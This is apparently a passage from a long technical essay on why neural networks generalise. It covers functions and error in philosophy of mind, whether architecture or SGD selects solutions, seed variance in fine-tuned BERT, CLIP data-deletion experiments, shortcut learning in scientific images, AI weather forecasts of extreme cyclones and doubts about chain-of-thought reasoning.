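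The architecture, the loss, the data, the starting parameters and the sequence of training steps are therefore enough to explain the output without mentioning the designers' wish. The wish explains why they made those choices, which is a reasonable but different question.

This also applies to chatbots. A user can get something different from the same weights, but only by asking for it in the prompt, which changes the input. In the card game that Chu and colleagues used, the fine-tuned models mostly failed even though the prompt stated that a jack was now worth 11.

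### What discarding failures achieves

Suppose engineers build 1,000 designs that each guess at random between two labels, and test each on ten unfamiliar inputs. On average, about one will get all ten right. If they keep only that one, they have a system with a perfect test record that will still be right half the time on new inputs.

A longer test largely prevents this. A design that errs on more than 5% of inputs from some source has less than one chance in 28,000 of getting 200 of them right in a row. If all 1,000 designs are that bad, the chance that any of them passes is below 4%. Discarding failures can therefore leave designs that are reliable, even on inputs that differ from the training data, if the test cases come from the same source as those inputs.

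This is the classical argument about training examples, applied to designs instead of functions, and it has the same limit. A test removes only the designs that fail one of its cases. If nobody tries a photograph with a yellow corner pixel, the classifier that reverses its answers when that pixel is not red will pass as easily as the ordinary one. The argument also requires fresh test cases, because engineers who consult the same test after every change gradually fit their designs to it.

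Selection explains why the surviving group is the way it is, but not how any member works. If a choir admits only people who can sing a high C, that rule explains why every member can sing one, but not how they do it. Similarly, testing explains why most image classifiers in use are good, but explaining why one of them labels a particular sketch "dog" requires examining its weights and the training that produced them.

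People drop tasks as well as designs. Nobody sells a transformer for deciding whether a long string contains an odd number of 1s; programmers use a two-line program instead. The economic usefulness that Belrose and Pope appeal to therefore reflects the tasks people didn't give up on and the techniques they kept after years of trying alternatives. It is weaker evidence of how a network will generalise on a kind of task nobody has worked on yet.

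Still, selection makes designers less dependent on the kind of insight Kokotajlo describes, because they can keep what works without having predicted that it would work or knowing why it does. Boge (2024) argues in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* that networks may succeed on large scientific data sets by using features for which no human has a concept. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unconscious cues from people nearby. In machine learning, a "Clever Hans" network relies on a shortcut. Boge considers the opposite case, in which the network has found something that generalises but its designers cannot tell what it is.

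Boge's main example is AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. In a 2020 competition, its predictions were as accurate as laboratory measurements in two thirds of the test cases. Boge quotes a staff member of the protein-folding game Foldit, who wrote that AlphaFold had improved the ability to predict structure from sequence without directly increasing understanding of how the two are related. Its designers wanted accurate structures, but they did not have to want, or know about, the features that the network uses to produce them.

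### Functions from history and functions from use

If the wishes of designers and users determined what counts as a mistake, a network with no designers or users could not make one. Some philosophers think that training can set a standard by itself. They reach this view by asking what makes a state inside a brain or a network represent cats.

Any account of representation has to allow for error, and the simple view that a belief is about whatever causes it does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains why with the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and believes she is looking at a cat. On the simple view, small foxes are among the causes of her belief, so the belief is about cats or small foxes, and she has made no mistake.

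A popular solution appeals to functions, which etiological theories define, roughly, as what a thing or its ancestors were selected for. The pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin because natural selection preserved it for doing so, and a damaged gland that secretes none still has that function but fails to perform it. Likewise, if natural selection preserved a kind of activity in frogs' brains because it carried information about flies, then the activity represents flies, and it misrepresents when something else triggers it. This standard is purely descriptive, so it does not imply that anybody ought to want melatonin or that frogs ought to catch flies.

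Nicholas Shea, Patrick Butlin and others hold that learning can confer functions too. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière apply this idea to language models. They distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next piece of text, from ultimate functions that concern the world. A model that only predicts text can be wrong about the next word, which is different from being wrong about uranium. Further training on human feedback changes this, because people rank the model's answers partly by whether they are true. In a later post on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the internal states that persist through this training do so because they carry information that helps the model give accurate answers, and so they acquire the function of carrying it.

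This account still gives people a role. The raters apply standards of honesty and helpfulness that somebody chose, and Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that designers' choices may count as a kind of selection, as they do for other artefacts. But on this account the standard is fixed at the time of training, so the functions stay the same even if the designer later changes their mind.

Functions could also come directly from intentions. A computer's trackpad has the function of moving the cursor because somebody designed it to do that or uses it for that. But nobody designs the parts of a trained network in this sense. An engineer who doesn't know that a particular unit exists cannot intend it to detect ears. According to *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), Hurshman argued in 2024 that the components of opaque networks have no functions derived from intentions,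 because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about what those components do.

*Doing without etiological functions* rejects this argument and proposes what it calls deployment functions. A system has the deployment function of doing X if people design, deploy or use it to do X. A component of that system has the deployment function of doing F if doing F contributes to the system's doing X, even if no one has any intentions about the component.

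An example is ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form plates that resist fracture. The Romans did not know about this mechanism and could not have conceived of it. But they wanted harbours that would survive the sea, and the plates make the concrete survive. So on this view, the minerals' function was to form plates, and a batch whose minerals formed none would have been defective. In the same way, a unit that helps a classifier by detecting ears would have the function of detecting ears.

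This seems a good answer to Hurshman, at least for parts that do help. It is less clear what to say about a part that never contributes anything. On "systemic" accounts, a part's function is whatever it contributes to the whole. The proposal differs from these accounts because it counts a part as malfunctioning when it fails to make its characteristic contribution. A part that never contributes anything has no characteristic contribution, so it cannot malfunction in this sense.

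### Which outputs are errors

The two accounts often agree on familiar inputs, because designers usually train a system for something close to its eventual use, but they differ on unfamiliar inputs.

| Output on an unfamiliar input | Judged by what training selected for | Judged by what people now use the system for |
|---|---|---|
| "Dog" for a cat with a yellow corner pixel | Arguably an error | Error |
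| The class that goes with the digit, when the vehicle belongs to the other class | Correct | Error if users want the vehicle, correct if they want the digit |
| An answer that counts a jack as 10, when the prompt gives 11 | Probably correct | Error |

The entry for the yellow pixel depends on an old problem about what frogs snap at. Where frogs live, small black dots are nearly always flies. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection therefore cannot settle whether a frog snaps at flies or at black dots, since both descriptions fit every successful snap. Belrose and Pope discuss this case and agree with the philosopher Alex Rosenberg that there is no precise fact about which description is right. If so, a frog's history does not determine whether snapping at a black dot that is not a fly is a mistake, and a network's history may not determine whether its response to a cat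 with a yellow pixel is a mistake.

A defender of etiological functions can explain why "dog" is an error in the pixel case, but the explanation does not work for the digit or the jack. The animal varied during training and tracking it affected the loss, while the pixel never varied, so responding to its colour had no effect. Training therefore selected for tracking the animal. The digit and the vehicle, however, varied together. The networks used the digit, and using it lowered the loss, so by the standard of their training they were right to keep using it. Fine-tuning likewise rewarded models for counting the jack as 10 every time.

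This may not trouble Coelho Mollo and Millière. They allow that the right theory for artificial networks might differ from the one for animals, and that a network's states may have "alien" contents, which need not match any human concept. A mild example would be a state that tracks the digit in one half of an image together with whatever usually accompanies it. But people who ask why a system succeeded or failed on a new input usually mean success by their own standard, not by one that the training data happened to supply.

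Deployment functions give the verdict people want in all three cases, and can do so for any input about which somebody has a definite wish, which makes them the better match for the intended function. But wishes can conflict or be absent. If two firms use identical weights for different purposes, the same output can be an error for one firm and not for the other. Designers may also have no wish about an input they never imagined, such as a photograph of an animal that is half wolf, and in that case no answer is wrong.

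### Why the output occurred

Deployment functions do not cause a network's outputs. If people started using a digit classifier to sort vehicles, its deployment function would change, but its output for any given input would not. *Doing without etiological functions* claims that deployment functions are relevant to explanation because researchers who study the insides of networks want to know how the parts contribute to the tasks people use the networks for. That describes much of this research fairly. But the explanations come from causal facts about what each part does, as with the plates in the concrete, and the intended use determines which of those facts are worth reporting.

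Etiological functions explain more, since they are claims about causes. If training selected a state for tracking the animal, then gradient descent strengthened that state because tracking the animal lowered the loss. This explains why the state is there and why the network gets familiar photographs right, but not what the network does with the yellow pixel. Selection during training acts only through the training examples, which don't determine how the network treats unfamiliar inputs. That also depends on the network's inductive bias, which neither account of functions covers.

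### Designs that come from theory

Designers' knowledge also gives people a reason to trust a system on untested cases. Kieval argues in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* that when scientists build well-founded theory into an architecture, they gain "defeasible warrant" for thinking that the trained model tracks structure that generalises. Further evidence could overturn this warrant.

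Kieval's example is again AlphaFold2. Its designers modified the attention layers so that the estimated distances between a protein's amino acids would respect the triangle inequality. If A is 4 units from B, and B is 5 units from C, then A and C can be no more than 9 units apart. The inequality holds for every possible protein, including those unlike the training data, because it is a fact about space. The designers knew it before they had any data, and building it in let the model benefit from their knowledge (in Ebtekar and colleagues' terms, from their information vantage point).

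Kieval thinks that when people apply a general-purpose architecture to a scientific problem with little regard for theory, it offers weaker warrant, even if it predicts as well on the available tests. The sine-wave experiment supports him. Without tests outside the training range, only someone who knew that the true function repeats would have had reason to prefer the network that received sin x and cos x.

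Such knowledge is evidence about a model, not an extra cause of its outputs. If one team builds a constraint from theory into its model, and another arrives by luck at a model that computes exactly the same function, the two models are equally reliable on new proteins. But only the first team has a reason, apart from test results, to expect its model to be reliable.

A theoretical reason for a design choice is only as reliable as the theory. If a designer mistook Aguilar and colleagues' lookalike polynomial for a sine wave and supplied sin x and cos x for that reason, the system would have a low error on every test from the training range but give wrong answers outside it. The triangle inequality carries much less of this risk, but it also narrows down the answer much less. It rules out impossible shapes, but countless possible shapes that a given protein does not have also satisfy it.

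## Does the architecture or the training procedure choose the solution?

Many solutions fit the training data even under a constraint such as the triangle inequality, and two of the explanations differ on what selects one. If most parameter settings that fit the data compute good functions, then gradient descent isn't special, because almost any method of finding a fit would work. If the path of training matters, other methods should do worse.

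### Two kinds of volume

One can test this by comparing stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a method that doesn't adjust the network step by step, such as guess-and-check, the random learner that Buzaglo and colleagues analysed. SGD is the usual form of gradient descent and computes each step from a small random batch of examples. If the networks from guess-and-check do as well on new inputs as the networks from SGD, the architecture is responsible for that success.

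The probability that guess-and-check returns a given function is the share of fitting parameter settings that compute it. For SGD, the probability is the share of starting points from which training ends at that function. The two could differ a lot, because training could reach a function from many starting points even if few of the fitting settings compute it. According to the volume hypothesis, they are close. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* defines this hypothesis as saying that, apart from the loss, relative volumes in parameter space mainly determine which networks gradient descent produces. The paper calls the strictest version unrealistically strong.

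### Evidence that random networks do as well

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared the two probabilities function by function. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units (about 1.9 million parameters) on 10,000 MNIST images to tell even digits from odd ones, and repeated the training up to a million times from different random starts. They identified each trained network by its labels for 100 further images. There are about 10³⁰ ways to label 100 images, and more than half of these contain between 47 and 53 errors.

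Guess-and-check would never get 10,000 labels right, so its results were estimated with a Gaussian process, a formula that is exact for randomly drawn networks with infinitely wide layers. The same few tens of labellings made up 90% of the probability under both SGD and the formula. The average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the formula.

The two probabilities also correlated well for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), for a recurrent network on film reviews, and for several variants of SGD. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the parameter-function map is the main reason training tends to find good solutions, and that the choice of optimiser has a smaller effect.

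The formula is the weak point because it describes infinitely wide networks, which do not learn new features. It could therefore miss an advantage of SGD on tasks that depend more on learned features than telling even digits from odd ones does. The test sets also had only 50 to 100 items.

In 2023, Chiang, Ni and colleagues ran guess-and-check on real networks and reported accuracy comparable to SGD's (*Loss Landscapes are All You Need*). They used LeNet, a small convolutional network with somewhat more than 10,000 parameters, on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The training sets had only 2 to 32 images, because the number of guesses needed rises quickly with each added image. Coin flips would label all 32 images correctly about once in four billion tries.

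In slides for a talk, *Loss landscape is all you need*, Chiang explains that the researchers rescaled the weights to a standard size and then compared only networks with similar training loss. Without this step, SGD would have done much better, because guess-and-check mostly finds solutions with higher loss. This limits the result considerably, since finding low-loss solutions may be exactly what SGD contributes.

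### Evidence that training adds something

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the experiment and found a second problem. Chiang and colleagues had drawn the starting weights uniformly between −1 and 1, which makes a network's outputs large. If z is the score of the right label minus the score of the wrong one, the loss is log(1 + e^(−z)). Its slope has size 1/(1 + e^z), which is 0.27 at z = 1 but about two billionths at z = 20. So once such a network classifies its training images correctly, SGD almost stops changing the weights, even if the boundary between the classes runs close to some of those images.

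With those starting weights and 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and guess-and-check averaged 82.8%. With standard starting weights, which are smaller, SGD rose to 96.3%. Guess-and-check's accuracy did not change, because multiplying all the weights in a layer of a ReLU network by the same positive number changes the scores but not which label scores highest.

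Peleg and Hein also ran SGD starting from networks found by guess-and-check. These networks already fitted the training images perfectly, but further training improved nearly all of them on new images. The better solutions must therefore be a small part of all the solutions that fit the training images, at least for training sets this small.

They then varied the size of three kinds of network, using at most 32 training images:

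| Change to the network | Guess-and-check | SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Wider layers | Almost no change | Better |
| More layers | Worse | Worse or no change |

The benefit of width therefore comes from SGD, and the harm from depth comes mainly from the architecture. The result for width fits the theorem of Buzaglo and colleagues quite well, since the theorem implies that spare width does a random learner little harm, not that it helps. The result for depth may not be general. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) examined a small network that had to separate points on a spiral. The fitting solutions with the most volume were very accurate, and their accuracy was higher in deeper networks.

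### Counting networks instead of drawing them

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, found a way past the limit of 32 images. Their networks had 75,958 to 151,862 weights, nearly all the same kind of object as before except that every weight was either +1 or −1. Let g(A, Q) be the number of weight settings that get A training images right and have test accuracy Q. The Wang-Landau algorithm, which physicists developed to count the states of a material at each energy, estimates g with a random walk:

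1. Flip a few weights, typically between three and nine.
2. Compute the new accuracies, A′ and Q′.
3. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)), using the current estimates of g.
4. Multiply the estimate for the walk's current position by a factor greater than 1, typically about 2.7 at first.

Common combinations of A and Q soon have high estimates, which pushes the walk towards rare ones. Once the walk visits every combination about equally often, the estimates are roughly proportional to the true counts. The researchers then bring the factor closer to 1 and repeat; the longest run took 645 hours. Among settings that classify every training image correctly, g peaks at the test accuracy of a typical network, so no one has to find such a network by luck.

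The table shows test accuracy in per cent for the basic network with ten classes. Full gradient descent uses all the training images at every step.

| Data | Training images | Random sampling | Full gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
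| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 69.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 75.7 |

Random sampling did worse in every case, including with a deeper network and with a wider one. Full-batch gradient descent usually matched or beat SGD, so the advantage over random sampling does not seem to come from the randomness of the batches.

Pakman and colleagues emphasise that the gap narrows as the training set grows. They use this to reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues, which used larger training sets and a method from molecular dynamics. In many of that study's models, typical low-loss solutions did at least as well as those found by carefully tuned SGD, though in one case the effect vanished for wide networks.

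The reconciliation is plausible, but the narrowing gap in accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two accuracies rising towards 100% must eventually get closer. On MNIST, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as full gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600, but on Fashion-MNIST the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The gap in accuracy also did not always narrow between 300 and 600 images.

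Ebtekar and colleagues cite this work and Chiang's as findings that random search generalises well. It does compared with guessing, which gets 10% with ten classes. On MNIST with 600 images, random sampling beats chance by 65 points and full gradient descent by 78.5. With 30 images, the margins are 18.5 and 48.7 points. Treating random sampling's margin as the architecture's contribution is crude, but it suggests that the architecture accounts for much of the accuracy above chance and that training adds a useful amount.

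The poisoned networks fit the training data but fail on new inputs. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) notes that they occupy much smaller volumes than ordinary solutions, which could explain why normal training never finds them. But this shows only that very bad solutions are rare. A typical random solution can be far better than a poisoned one and still worse than the one SGD finds.

It is unclear how far these results apply to large systems. Guess-and-check reaches only a few dozen images, and the counting method only 600, with weights unlike those of practical networks. The Gaussian process reaches 45,000 examples, but only by assuming infinitely wide networks. None of these experiments used a transformer, and all of them tested networks on the same kind of data they were trained on.

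### The same question on unfamiliar inputs

Two networks that agree on familiar inputs may still disagree on unfamiliar ones. Mingard and colleagues counted two networks as the same function if they gave the same labels to 100 images of digits from the same source as the training data. By that test, a network that reversed its answers whenever a corner pixel changed colour would have counted as identical to one that did not.

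An advantage on familiar inputs may not carry over to unfamiliar ones. Peleg and Hein attribute SGD's success to its bias toward wide margins, but in the linear model with duplicated features, the same bias spread weight onto the copies and made the model fail when the copies changed. Training could therefore do better than random sampling on the usual test and worse on a shifted one.

The best-known evidence on how solutions vary comes from *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019). McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies started with the same pretrained weights and used the same data. They differed only in the random seed, which set the final layer's starting weights and the order of the training examples.

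The 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on familiar sentence pairs, but between 0.0% and 66.2% on pairs that swap the subject and the object. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", although the two sentences contain the same words. A copy that scored zero classified every second sentence as following from the first, as one would expect if it relied on shared words. Even the best copy was wrong about a third of the time, so none had reliably learned the intended rule.

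The copies seem to fall into two groups. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes one group that used syntax with some success and another that treated sentences roughly as unordered bags of words. It cites work by Juneja and colleagues showing that the groups lie in separate basins of the loss. Moving from one copy's weights to another's raises the loss only a little within a group, but much more between groups. So the seed apparently determined which basin a copy entered, and more training of the same kind would probably not have moved it out.

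*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) treats such spread as a case of underspecification, which it examines across several domains.

A larger model can vary more between training runs than a smaller one. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT on a small dataset of sentence pairs. The error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. Much of the smaller model's spread was due to luck on the particular test sentences. On an unlimited test set, the estimated standard deviations would be 0.21 and 2.08, so the larger model's variance would be about 100 times the smaller model's.

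These are still small models by current standards, and the experiment with two sizes used familiar inputs, so the results do not settle whether today's language models vary as much. Broader training data might have removed the word-overlap shortcut, which would reduce the spread on this test. But all 100 copies of BERT shared a single pretraining run, so the experiment did not measure how much would change if the pretraining were repeated, which is very expensive for a large model.

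### What the spread means for each explanation

The 100 copies shared an architecture, training data, designers and the world they were learning about, so none of these can explain why one copy scored 0% and another 66.2%. These shared factors can explain only what the copies had in common, such as scoring about 84% on familiar pairs.

Random sampling would also produce a spread between seeds, so the spread doesn't show that the training procedure is what matters. If two rules each fill a large part of the fitting region, some random draws will land on one and some on the other. The spread is therefore evidence against the idea that a single simplest function dominates, but it is compatible with the volume hypothesis.

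Suppose 70 of 100 networks learn one rule and 30 learn another. If, as the simplicity view suggests, a function's probability is proportional to 2^(−K), where K is its complexity in bits, the two rules differ by only about 1.2 bits. By the same formula, the rule that reverses its answers for one pixel was about 4,000 times less likely than the ordinary rule. Networks trained from different random seeds should therefore disagree about word order but agree about the pixel. This seems right, but nobody has measured K for sentence rules, so for now the formula can describe the split but not predict it.

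If the training procedure chooses the solution, the spread shows that the starting point and the order of examples are part of its implicit bias. The theorems about linear models do not capture this, because in those models gradient descent from zero reaches the same solution regardless of the order. McCoy and colleagues suggest that reducing the spread may require models with stronger inductive biases. Adding sentence pairs with swapped subjects and objects might also reduce it, since a rule based on word overlap would no longer fit the data.

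### An experiment that would decide

To settle whether the architecture or the training procedure determines the solution, researchers would need to compare the distribution of accuracy on unfamiliar inputs in two sets of networks, one trained from many random seeds and the other sampled at random from all solutions that fit the training data. If 30% of the networks in each set use syntax, the training procedure has no effect on how often networks use it. If 30% of the trained networks use syntax but only 1% of the sampled ones do, the training procedure favors syntax. The two sets should also be equally accurate on familiar inputs, because otherwise a difference on unfamiliar inputs might only reflect better performance overall.

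A small version looks feasible now. In the Wang-Landau method, Q can be accuracy on any set of images, including digits whose colour no longer matches the label. The longest published run took almost a billion steps per walker for about 150,000 binary weights, which is discouraging for language models. One could instead freeze a pretrained language model and sample only a small set of added weights, then fine-tune the same added weights from hundreds of seeds. That would test only the last stage of training, but that is the stage in which the 100 copies of BERT came to generalize differently.

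## Does success survive when similar training examples are removed?

CLIP's training data may have helped it succeed on sketches by including similar sketches or by ruling out shortcuts. To find out which, researchers have deleted the similar examples, retrained the system and tested it again.

Sceptics expect much of the success to disappear when similar training examples are removed. A set of sketches was a hard test for networks trained on ImageNet's photographs, but a network trained on images from the web may have already seen many similar sketches. Sceptics also suspect that networks rely on shortcuts that happen to work in the test as well as in training.

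### Deleting the closest matches

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found overlap between standard test sets and the web images in LAION-400M. They measured the similarity of two images by how closely a trained CLIP model's representations of them pointed in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum. About 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of sketches, had near-duplicates in LAION, while 0.04% had near-duplicates in ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly classified 35% of the sketches whose closest match in LAION had a similarity of only 0.38, and up to 69% of those with near-duplicates.

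That correlation doesn't show that the similar images caused the success. An odd drawing of a teapot may be hard for any network and also have few close matches on the web. So Mayilvahanan and colleagues deleted the matches:

1. For each test sketch, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set.
2. They removed every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than that one.
3. They retrained CLIP from scratch on what was left.

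The procedure removed 8.3 million images, about 4% of a collection of 201 million (deduplicated LAION plus ImageNet). The remaining web images were no closer to any test sketch than ImageNet was.

Removing training images that closely matched the test sketches lowered CLIP's accuracy on the sketches from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ordinary ImageNet network with the same accuracy as CLIP on standard photographs would be expected to score about 14% on the sketches. Close matches therefore account for only about 5 points of the 36-point gap between CLIP and such a network. Removing the close matches for six test sets at once lowered accuracy on the sketches only slightly further, to 44.1%.

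### Deleting a whole style

For a test sketch of a dog, this procedure deleted the most similar sketches of dogs but left sketches of cats and chairs. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) removed images by style instead. They labelled 19,000 LAION images as natural, ambiguous or renditions. Natural images were mostly photographs, with fine texture, and renditions were sketches, paintings and graphics with flat or simplified texture. They trained classifiers on most of these labels and used them to sort the whole collection, setting thresholds so that 98% of the images accepted as natural really were.

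At least 6.4% of the images left after the earlier deletions, more than ten million pictures, were renditions. The new training set contained 57 million natural images and almost no renditions. The researchers also removed images of the wrong style from the test sets. The table shows the average accuracy, in per cent, of CLIP models each trained on 57 million images.

| Training images | Natural test images | Renditions |
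|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Natural, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Models trained without renditions were less than half as accurate on renditions as models trained on the random sample. Replacing some of the photographs with renditions closed the gap. Collecting more photographs does not seem to close it, since the ratio was about the same for training sets of 4 million images as for 57 million.

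Models learn something about drawings from photographs, though much less than CLIP's original scores suggested. Mayilvahanan and colleagues' conclusion that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization" is therefore a little too strong. An accuracy of 17.8% is far better than guessing among hundreds of classes, and models trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

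The two experiments are compatible, although they seem to conflict. CLIP can do without sketches that closely resemble the test sketch, but not without any sketches in its training data. Perhaps it learns from other drawings how sketching changes an object's appearance, and applies this to dogs it knows from photographs. It would then be combining familiar parts in a new way, so the training data would need to cover the parts but not every combination. Neither experiment establishes this, because less similar sketches of dogs may have survived the first deletion. Removing every sketch of a dog while keeping all the other sketches would test the explanation.

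### Recognising shape without texture

Drawings may be hard for a network trained on photographs because drawings lack texture. A photograph of a cat shows its fur as well as its outline. A network that relies on fur will do well on photographs and badly on line drawings, so fur is a shortcut if people want the network to recognise drawings too.

A team led by Biyu J. He of New York University tested this in a study published in *iScience* in September 2026. They took pictures of familiar things, such as butterflies, cars and corn on the cob, and separately altered the overall shape, the internal parts and the texture. They then showed the altered pictures to people and to more than 200 networks. Voss (2026) reports in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot* that all the networks did worse than people when overall shape was the only useful cue.

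The cause is less clear than the result. By Voss's account, the team argues that the problem is structural and not a matter of data or scale. But its leading hypothesis is at least partly about data, since it holds that networks learn to use texture because texture correlates so reliably with the label in large photograph collections. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, attributes the problem to architecture instead. He argues that purely feed-forward convolutional networks will keep relying on texture however much data they get, and that recognising shape requires designs that combine information from across the whole image.

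*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) offers some support for this. It tested 86 models on pairs of images that had the same local texture but whose parts were arranged to show different objects. A model had to recognise both objects. Scores varied widely, and the transformers DINOv2 and SigLIP2 were among the best. High scores depended on attention between distant parts of the image, and performance collapsed when the researchers limited how far attention could reach.

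The best models had also been trained differently from most of the others, without labels or with captions, so this comparison doesn't isolate architecture either. It does show that networks that do worse than people still differ widely in how much they use overall shape. Those that use it more should cope better with drawings, though the anagrams don't test that directly.

### Accurate networks that use the wrong signal

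Shortcuts are harder to notice in scientific images, because few people can tell by looking whether a network's answer is sensible. Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates* describes an example that Redad Mehdi and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University published in October 2026. The task was to estimate the proportions of two crystal structures in a titanium alloy from X-ray diffraction patterns. Scattered X-rays form bright features called Bragg reflections, which a physicist would measure because their positions depend on the spacing of the atoms.

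The researchers compared two networks that trained first on ImageNet photographs and last on the same 250 experimental patterns. In between, one of them also trained on simulated patterns. Both were accurate on conventional tests. But robustness tests and maps of which areas influenced the predictions showed that the network trained without simulated patterns relied on background texture and pixel noise, while the other relied on the Bragg reflections.

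Noise can predict the right answer if, for example, samples with different compositions were measured under slightly different conditions. A network that relies on noise would probably fail with a new detector, even though the physics would be unchanged. Simulated patterns presumably helped because they lacked this link between noise and composition, so a rule based on noise would not have fitted them. The 250 real patterns alone would have done little to exclude such a rule.

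A strange-looking cue isn't always a shortcut, though. *LiNiO2/NiO Phase Prediction Using Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) describes a network that distinguishes two nickel compounds by their electron diffraction patterns. For some predictions, the most influential areas were close around the bright spots or in seemingly empty regions, but not on the spots themselves. An empty region can be real evidence if one compound produces a spot there and the other does not. A heatmap shows where a network is sensitive, but not whether the information there would still be useful on other data.

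In *Anatomy of a Failure*, Kwark and colleagues (2026) measured how much a shortcut reduced accuracy. They imaged slices of prostate tissue in two ways and trained networks to detect tumours. One set of images showed tissue coloured with pathologists' standard dye. The other recorded how the same tissue absorbed infrared light at ten wavelengths, which reveals more about its chemistry. On new patients, the networks trained on stained tissue were right 83.9% of the time, and the infrared networks only 76.4%.

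The infrared images did contain the necessary information. Oh and colleagues used another network to convert them into artificial stained images, and a classifier trained on those images reached 83.2%. The infrared classifiers had made little use of the tissue's structure. Blurring each image to a single average spectrum and retraining lowered their scores by less than half a point, but lowered the stained-tissue networks' scores by more than 20 points.

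Oh and colleagues attribute this to simplicity bias. Average colour was already a fairly good predictor in the infrared images, so the networks relied on it and made little use of harder features, much as networks had ignored vehicles when an easy digit was available. The 76.4% might have passed for success without the comparison to networks trained on stained tissue. Standard techniques for making networks more robust did not solve the problem, perhaps because researchers had developed them mainly for ordinary photographs.

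### Storms stronger than any in training

Similar examples are easier to remove cleanly for storms than for pictures, because meteorologists already rank storms by strength. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts the weather from past records. They trained one version on all the data, another on data without any tropical cyclones of Category 3 or above, and others on data missing those cyclones only in the North Atlantic or only in the western Pacific. They then tested every version on later storms of Category 5, the strongest class.

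All the versions were about equally good at forecasting global weather. But the one trained without strong cyclones anywhere could not forecast Category 5 storms accurately, so it had not learned to extrapolate from weaker ones. The versions whose training data lacked strong cyclones in only one ocean basin had some skill at forecasting them there.

Networks often handle new combinations but seldom handle values outside the training range, the same division that appeared with objects in photographs. A Category 5 storm in the Atlantic is a new combination if the training data include strong storms in the Pacific and weak ones in the Atlantic. If the data include no strong storms at all, its strength is outside the training range. Success across basins was not guaranteed, because the inputs contain clues to location, and a network could have learned that strong storms happen only in the Pacific.

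In a 2026 paper, Sun and colleagues use "translocation", their term for the transfer of experience from one region to another, to explain forecasts of Dubai's record rainfall in 2024. The rainfall had no precedent there but resembled events elsewhere. If they are right, an event with no local precedent can still be fairly similar to events in a model's global training data.

Conventional forecasting models do not face the same difficulty, because they solve equations for the movement of air and heat that hold in strong storms as well as weak ones. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2026 that such models outperformed AI on record-breaking extremes. AI models also have trouble with storms that behave unusually. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) examined Pangu-Weather, another AI model, on cyclones from 2020 to 2024. Pangu-Weather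 predicted their tracks better than conventional models overall, but did worse on the rare storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

Newer AI models have improved. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three of them on 178 tropical cyclones. The two operational models had a larger advantage over a leading physics-based system near cyclones than across the globe, which counts against the idea that AI is generally poor at forecasting dangerous weather. But the models' training data still included strong cyclones, so the result doesn't show that they can extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones. That ability may not matter to forecasters until a storm is stronger than any on record.

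### Is step-by-step reasoning a mirage?

Language models often answer hard questions better when they first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. Zhao and colleagues argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) that these steps imitate reasoning in the training data, so they should go wrong as questions become less like that data. This is hard to test on commercial models because outsiders don't know exactly what data the companies used. Zhao and colleagues therefore built an artificial environment called DataAlchemy and trained language models in it from scratch, so they had full control over what was new to the models.

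Researchers varied the task, the length of the reasoning and the format of the question. The models' reasoning was brittle when these differed from those in the training data, and the researchers describe such reasoning as a mirage.

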